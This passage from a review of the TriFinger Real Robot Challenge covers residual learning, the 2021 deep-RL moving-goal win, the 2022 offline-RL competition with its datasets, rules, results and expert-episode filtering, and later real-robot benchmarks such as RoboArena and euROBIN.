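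Residual policy learning, in which a neural network adds small adjustments to an existing controller's commands, helped less. The network could change each joint's torque by at most 0.05 newton-metres, about an eighth of the maximum. The team trained the networks in simulation for a million steps with SAC, then ran them on the real robot without domain randomization or further training. The adjustments cut the planning controller's drop rate at level 3 from 40% to zero and its average final error from 8.47 to 1.74 cm, but they did not improve the other two controllers.

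The size of the gain for the planning controller is doubtful. In the tuning experiment, the same controller had an average error of only 2.15 cm at the same level before any tuning, so the 20 attempts without the correction may have gone unusually badly. The finding that the learned corrections did little harm on the real robot is more secure. Funk and colleagues attribute this to the adjustments being small and to the underlying controllers, which counteract growing errors.

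### 2021: reinforcement learning wins with a moving goal

In 2021 the organizers brought back the cube and made the goal move. The robot had 30 seconds for the first target position, to allow time for picking up the cube, and after that the target changed every 10 seconds. Orientation no longer counted. Six teams qualified in simulation, and four submitted a final program for this task:

| Team | Method | Median score |
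|---|---|---|
| thriftysnipe | reinforcement learning | −11,586 |
| decimalswift | hand-designed position control | −14,714 |
| grumpyzebra | learned choice of contact points, classical control of the fingers | −29,333 |
| dopeytacos | – | −35,920 |

Decimalswift extended troubledhare's position controller from the year before with smoother paths between targets. Thriftysnipe, a team from University College Dublin and Dublin City University, used hardly any knowledge of robotics. *Solving the Real Robot Challenge Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Roldan Sanchez et al., 2021) describes how the team's policy learned the task from scratch in simulation.

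They used DDPG, the algorithm the TriFinger's designers had first tested the robot with. In DDPG, one network estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring, and another, the policy, learns to choose actions with high estimates. For the horizontal position, the policy received a reward of 0 when the cube was within 2 cm of the goal and −1 otherwise. This reward takes almost no work to design but, like CausalWorld's overlap score, it gives an untrained policy little to learn from.

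Hindsight experience replay solves this problem by changing the goal after an attempt. Suppose the policy should push the cube to the left but pushes it to the right. When the algorithm later learns from this attempt, it replaces the original goal with the place on the right for some of the steps. The failed attempt then becomes an example of how to push a cube to the right.

Hindsight replay works badly for lifting. Early in training the cube is nearly always on the floor, so most of the substituted goals would be there too, and the policy would lose reward for briefly lifting the cube. McCarthy and colleagues therefore substituted only the horizontal part of the goal and kept the original height. A separate reward rose steadily as the cube approached the right height, and the penalty for being too high was half that for being too low. Training took about two thirds as long as with standard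 hindsight replay, but still needed roughly 10 million steps, or six days of simulated experience.

To move from simulation to the robot, the team first trained in an ordinary simulation and then continued with domain randomization. They varied the friction, the damping and the cube's mass and width from episode to episode, and added noise to what the policy observed and did. Different training runs produced different ways of holding the cube. One policy pinched it between two fingertips and supported it with the third, while another cradled it between the robot's forearms. For comparison, the team also trained a policy that only pushed the cube along the floor. In ten episodes each, they scored on average:

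| Policy | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pinching | −6,198 | −11,489 |
| Cradling | −6,349 | −14,207 |
| Pushing | −20,399 | −22,137 |

Pinching and cradling were almost equally good in simulation, so the team could not have picked the better one without the real robot. Pushing's performance dropped the least on the real robot, but it was already low in simulation. The real cube seemed to slide more easily than the simulated one, and the policies had trouble getting hold of it. Sometimes a finger also got stuck pressing the cube against the wall. As a makeshift remedy, the team executed 7 random actions whenever the cube had failed to reach the target's horizontal position for 50 steps in a row (2.5 seconds). McCarthy and colleagues see the lack of any training on real-robot data as the main limitation of their approach.

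Wüthrich and colleagues compared how the top two entries moved. Decimalswift's controller was slow but held the cube firmly and rarely dropped it. Thriftysnipe's policy moved very fast and dropped the cube more often, but picked it up again quickly. The organizers doubt that an engineer would have designed such a strategy by hand. It suits the scoring rule, which penalizes every moment the cube is away from the target and has no separate penalty for a drop. The slower controller might well be better for a fragile object.

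The result is good evidence that a policy trained only in simulation could beat careful engineering on a real robot. It doesn't show that RL had overtaken the methods of 2020, because the 2021 task left out orientation, which had determined the outcome of the earlier cube round.

### Twenty-five dice

In the last round of 2021, the robot had to arrange 25 dice, each 22 mm wide, into a given pattern on the floor. Any die could get in the way of the others. The organizers scored the result from the camera images by counting the pixels that showed dice outside the target areas. None of the teams solved the task, and the organizers' paper discusses only the moving-goal results for that year.

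Wüthrich and colleagues concluded that they could not easily predict how hard or engaging a task would be, or what kinds of solutions it would encourage. Teams lose interest if a task is so easy that solving it achieves little, and they give up if it is too hard. The organizers therefore had high hopes for letting researchers use the robots for their own projects, since some of the tasks those researchers chose might become shared benchmarks.

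## The 2022 challenge: learning only from recorded data

The winning team in 2020 used hand-written movements, and the winner of the moving-goal task in 2021 used a policy trained in simulation. In 2022 the organizers ruled out both approaches. They gave each team recordings of TriFingers and required the teams to learn their policies only from that data.

Offline RL is reinforcement learning from a fixed set of recorded data, with no new trials. The recordings contain what the robot observed at each step, what it did and how much reward it received. Behavioural cloning is a simpler method that trains a neural network to predict the recorded action from the observation, without using the reward. If the recorded robot often dropped the cube, a policy trained this way will tend to drop it too.

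Offline RL should be able to do better, because the rewards show which actions worked well. But it cannot test its estimates. Suppose the recordings contain only gentle pushes, and the algorithm wrongly estimates that a hard shove would bring a higher reward. In ordinary RL, the robot would try the shove and overshoot the target, and the algorithm would correct its estimate, but in offline RL the error remains and the policy learns to shove. Many offline algorithms therefore keep the policy close to the recorded actions.

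### The rules

Most researchers tested offline RL algorithms only in simulators. In their paper on the challenge, Gürtler and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how far those results would carry over to real robots. NeurIPS's *Real Robot Challenge III* describes the competition as a place to compare the algorithms on real-world data. Hand-written movements or extra practice would have spoiled the comparison, since a team could then have won without learning much from the recordings. The main rules were:

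- Teams could use any learning method, but no engineered behaviour.
- Each policy had to learn from one dataset. Teams could not combine datasets or add simulated data.
- Teams could not train on data from their own test runs. The system sent them only scores, statistics and a video.
- Teams could select recordings by their content, but not by their place in the file.

The ban on new trials applied only to the training data, and teams could still use scores from the real robots to choose their training settings. They submitted 1,660 jobs between August and October 2022. One team, jealousjaguar, automated its submissions so it could follow a policy's real-world score during training.

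### How the organizers made the recordings

The organizers first needed policies worth imitating. They adapted the method from *Transferring Dexterous Manipulation from GPU Simulation to a Remote Real-World TriFinger* (Allshire, Mittal and colleagues, 2021), which had trained a single policy to pick up a cube and move it to any position and orientation. The simulator ran 16,384 copies of the robot at once on one graphics card. With domain randomization, training took 4 billion steps, or about a day.

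Allshire and colleagues described the cube's pose by the positions of its eight corners. Researchers usually describe it by a position and a rotation, and then have to decide how many centimetres of error are as bad as a given angle. With corners, both errors are measured as distances. If a 6.5 cm cube is in the right place but rotated a quarter turn too far, each corner is 6.5 cm from where it should be.

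The best policy moved the cube to within 2 cm and 22 degrees of the goal in 82.5% of 40 attempts on a real TriFinger. Policies whose training reward treated position and rotation separately succeeded in only 55% to 60%. The best policy was trained entirely in simulation, with cubes within 3% of the normal size. In simulation, it still succeeded more than 80% of the time with cubes at 60% or 120% of that size, but only 47% of the time with boxes of random proportions. The team could not test other sizes or shapes on the real robots because the cluster offered only one size of cube.

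For the challenge, the organizers trained one expert policy for each of two tasks and recorded them on six real robots:

- In Push, the robot had 15 seconds to move the cube to a random position on the floor. Each dataset contains 16 hours of recordings, or 3,840 episodes.
- In Lift, it had 30 seconds to bring the cube to a random position up to 10 cm high and a random orientation. Each dataset contains 20 hours, or 2,400 episodes.

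Each task had an expert dataset and a mixed one. In the mixed datasets, half the episodes came from the expert policy and half from a weaker one. The weaker policy was an early version from the same training run, with random noise added to its commands.

An episode counted as a success if the cube was within 2 cm of the goal at the end and, for Lift, within 22 degrees of the right orientation. According to the companion benchmark by Gürtler and colleagues, the cube reached the goal pose at some point in 87% of the expert's real Lift episodes but was there at the end in only 66%. The expert sometimes dropped the cube, failed to grip it firmly, or could not tip it onto the right face. In simulation, the cube was at the goal pose at the end of 87% of the expert's episodes.

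The ranking depended mainly on reward. For a distance *x* in metres between the cube and its goal, the reward at each step was:

*k*(*x*) = 4 / (*e*³⁰ˣ + 2 + *e*⁻³⁰ˣ)

The reward was 1 for a perfectly placed cube, about 0.92 for a cube 2 cm away, and about 0.18 for a cube 10 cm away. For Lift, the organizers averaged the reward over the cube's corners. The policies acted 50 times a second, so the theoretical maximum return (total reward) was 750 for Push and 1,500 for Lift. A team's score was its average return over the four datasets, so Lift counted for more, as the organizers intended.

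### A narrow win for cloning

The table gives the returns, with success rates in brackets, for the four prize-winning teams and for four standard algorithms that Gürtler and colleagues included for comparison:

| Policy | Push, expert data | Push, mixed data | Lift, expert data | Lift, mixed data | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies that made the data | 660 (92%) | 429 (51%) | 1,064 (66%) | 851 (40%) | 751 |
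| 1. excludedrice | 624 (82%) | 635 (83%) | 956 (48%) | 923 (46%) | 784.5 |
| 2. decimalcurlew | 639 (80%) | 613 (71%) | 841 (28%) | 717 (13%) | 702.5 |
| 3. superiordinosaur | 618 (80%) | 575 (69%) | 856 (40%) | 571 (11%) | 655 |
| 3. jealousjaguar | 639 (79%) | 561 (59%) | 855 (25%) | 506 (3%) | 640 |
| CRR | 638 (87%) | 621 (84%) | 890 (54%) | 707 (29%) | 714 |
| IQL | 592 (75%) | 555 (68%) | 900 (48%) | 574 (15%) | 655 |
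| AWAC | 623 (80%) | 567 (69%) | 747 (31%) | 481 (12%) | 605 |
| Plain behavioural cloning | 562 (74%) | 388 (48%) | 676 (28%) | 437 (9%) | 516 |

Excludedrice, a University College Dublin team, picked out the expert's episodes from the mixed data and then used behavioural cloning on them. Both members had helped write the winning entry for the moving-goal task in 2021. Decimalcurlew used TD3+BC, an offline RL algorithm that adds a cloning term, and trained the policy to act similarly in similar situations so that sensor noise would disturb it less. Superiordinosaur, a single independent researcher, used behavioural cloning and smoothed the camera's estimates of the cube's position, ignoring late or doubtful ones. Jealousjaguar used the offline RL algorithm IQL.

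Excludedrice was the only team to score higher overall than the policies that made the data, but it did not outperform the expert. It scored lower than the data on both expert datasets and higher only on the mixed ones, where the weak policy lowers the average. On mixed Lift, it succeeded in 46% of episodes, compared with 40% for the whole dataset and 68% for the expert half.

Excludedrice's victory also looks narrower when compared with the standard algorithms. CRR, which copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those it estimates are better than average, had a higher success rate than excludedrice on three of the four datasets. Excludedrice won because of the mixed Lift dataset, where it succeeded in 46% of episodes, compared with 29% for CRR.

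The comparison isn't quite even, because the organizers had tuned the standard algorithms for Lift on a simulated version of the mixed dataset. This took a lot of computation and did not always help on the real robots. On mixed Lift, tuning raised CRR's success rate from 17% to 29%. IQL's success rate rose from 11% to 15%, but its average return fell from 827 to 574.

### Why weak examples did harm

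A mixed dataset contains only half as much expert data as an expert dataset, so a policy might do worse simply because it has fewer good examples. To test this, Gürtler and colleagues trained policies on the expert half of the mixed data alone. The real-robot success rates for Lift, with the tuned settings, were:

| Algorithm | 20 hours of expert data | 10 hours of expert data | The same 10 hours plus 10 hours of weak data |
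|---|---|---|---|
| CRR | 54% | 37% | 29% |
| IQL | 48% | 30% | 15% |
| AWAC | 31% | 36% | 12% |
| Plain behavioural cloning | 28% | 25% | 9% |

The datasets in the last two columns contain the same expert episodes, so the further drop must come from the weak ones. A drop is expected for cloning, which copies good and bad actions alike, but the other three algorithms use the reward and should have been able to discount the weak actions. Gürtler and colleagues concluded that these three still behaved too much like cloning. CRR coped well in Push, where the expert's returns were far above the weak policy's. It succeeded in 78% of episodes when trained on the expert half alone and 84% with the weak data added.

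### Finding the expert in the mixed data

Excludedrice's solution was to remove the weak episodes before training. Selecting the episodes with the highest returns worked fairly well for Push but not for Lift, in which a good policy often drops the cube and a weak one sometimes gets lucky. If the team kept only the top 10% of Lift episodes, nearly all came from the expert, but there were too few to train a good policy. Wang, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Expert Behavior in Offline Training Datasets Improves Behavioral Cloning*, describe how the team instead trained a network to recognize the expert:

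1. Take the 10% of episodes with the highest returns as the first examples of expert behaviour.
2. Make counterexamples by pairing the observations in these episodes with random actions, their actions with random observations, and random observations with random actions.
3. Train a neural network to tell the examples from the counterexamples.
4. Run the network on every step of every episode in the dataset, and average its estimates of the probability that the expert was in control.
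5. Keep the episodes whose average exceeds a threshold, 0.95 for Lift and 0.96 for Push. Use them as the new examples and repeat from step 2 until the selection stops changing.

The team used artificial counterexamples because it had no reliable examples of the weak policy, and low-scoring episodes would have included many of the expert's failures. The loop needed three rounds for Push and four for Lift. After the competition, the organizers revealed which policy had produced each episode, which showed that the network had sorted every Push episode correctly. The team also reports very high accuracy for Lift.

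The method depends on a consistent expert that produced a large share of the data. It also needs some way to find the first examples, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They set the threshold by trial and error, based on how well the resulting policies performed. The noise in the weak policy's commands may have made the sorting easier than it would be with data from, say, two human operators of different skill.

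Filtering leaves less data, so the team used the robot's symmetry to triple what remained. The three fingers stand 120 degrees apart around a circular table, so rotating the whole scene by 120 degrees turns a recording of the first finger pushing the cube into one of the next finger pushing it from a new direction. The program rotates the cube's position and reassigns each finger's readings and commands to its neighbour.

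Real fingers differ slightly in friction and motor strength, so the rotated recordings are not quite accurate. The team therefore trained on the enlarged dataset for 500,000 steps and then on the original recordings for another 200,000, with smaller adjustments.

In the team's own tests, plain cloning scored 489 on mixed Lift. Filtering raised the score to 917, the rotated data raised it to 980, and the final training on original recordings raised it to 1,038. The gain from filtering is clear, but the two later gains are uncertain because each score comes from only 15 episodes, and results varied by 200 to 300 points from one episode to the next.

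The results conflict on whether cloning is better than offline RL when all the data come from an expert. On expert Lift data, Wang and colleagues scored 928 with cloning and 792 with CRR, while the organizers scored 676 with cloning and 890 with CRR, even though both groups took CRR from the same software library. Implementation details seem to matter as much as the choice of algorithm. For data from imperfect experts, *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering* (2025) also recommends filtering, but follows it with offline RL instead of cloning.

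### Simulation, noise and an unfamiliar robot

The companion benchmark also includes datasets from a simulated TriFinger, which let Gürtler and colleagues compare offline learning in simulation and on real robots. The learned policies fell further behind the expert on the real robots. In simulated Lift, the expert succeeded in 87% of episodes, and policies trained on its recordings with CRR and AWAC both reached 84%. On real robots, the expert reached 66%, CRR 54% and AWAC only 31%. The real-robot policies had learned from real recordings, so the gap is not a failure of sim-to-real transfer.

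Sensor noise cannot be the whole explanation. The team measured the noise in the real robots' observations and actions, then recorded new simulated datasets with up to twice as much. Performance declined only slowly as the noise increased. The simulator already included the delays in observing and acting, so the remaining likely causes are the soft fingertips' contact with the cube and the slight bending of the robot's limbs. The team did not test either directly.

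Changing the robot did not cause similar problems. The team took policies trained on the expert data and ran them on a robot that had supplied none of it. With default settings, CRR succeeded in 91% of Push episodes and 64% of Lift episodes on this robot, compared with 87% and 57% in the main tests. The other algorithms also performed about as well as before. The training data came from six robots, and the expert's performance varied noticeably between them, which probably helped. But this was a mild test of generalization, because the extra robot had the same design and handled the same kind of cube.

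### Later use and newer shared tests

The clearest reuse of the recordings comes from the winners' university. *Dataset Clustering for Improved Offline Policy Learning* (2024), from University College Dublin and Dublin City University, extends the idea of filtering to datasets made by an unknown number of policies. The method averages the actions in each episode and looks for a group of episodes with similar averages. It trains a network to find the rest of that group, removes the group and repeats the process on the remaining episodes. The mixed Push and Lift datasets were two of its ten test cases. Across all ten, the groups matched the true policies with an average score of 0.987, where 1 is a perfect match.

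For *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), researchers trained a TriFinger to move a cube by cloning 30 demonstrations they had collected themselves, instead of using the organizers' recordings. The organizers have also published versions of their datasets with camera images, which they did not use in their own benchmark because the cluster had no graphics cards at the time.

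Newer shared tests on real robots cover a much wider range of tasks. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spreads evaluation across seven universities that own the same type of robot arm. An evaluator requests two policies from a central server without being told which they are, sets up any scene and gives the robot a task in words. Both policies attempt the task from the same starting position. The evaluator scores each one and chooses a winner, and a statistical model uses the results to rank the policies, accounting for task difficulty.

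After 612 such comparisons of seven policies, the resulting ranking matched the one from running every policy on every task more closely than a conventional fixed set of tests did. The method only works for policies that can attempt unfamiliar tasks without retraining, which the TriFinger policies of 2022 could not do. Atreya and colleagues say Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two language models, inspired their work. They describe centrally hosted robot challenges as hard to extend to many tasks and places.

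The European network euROBIN still brings teams together in one place, but rewards them for sharing their work. *Transferability Through Cooperative Competitions* (Serra, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) describes its first such event, held in Nancy in November 2024 with 15 institutions. A team that completed part of a task with another team's software, hardware or data earned ten times the usual points and gave a quarter of them to the makers. Teams mostly reused object recognition, speech software and data such as maps. They rarely reused the low-level controllers that move a particular robot. Robots also struggled to handle objects in unfamiliar kitchens. The paper cites neither TriFinger nor the Real Robot Challenge.
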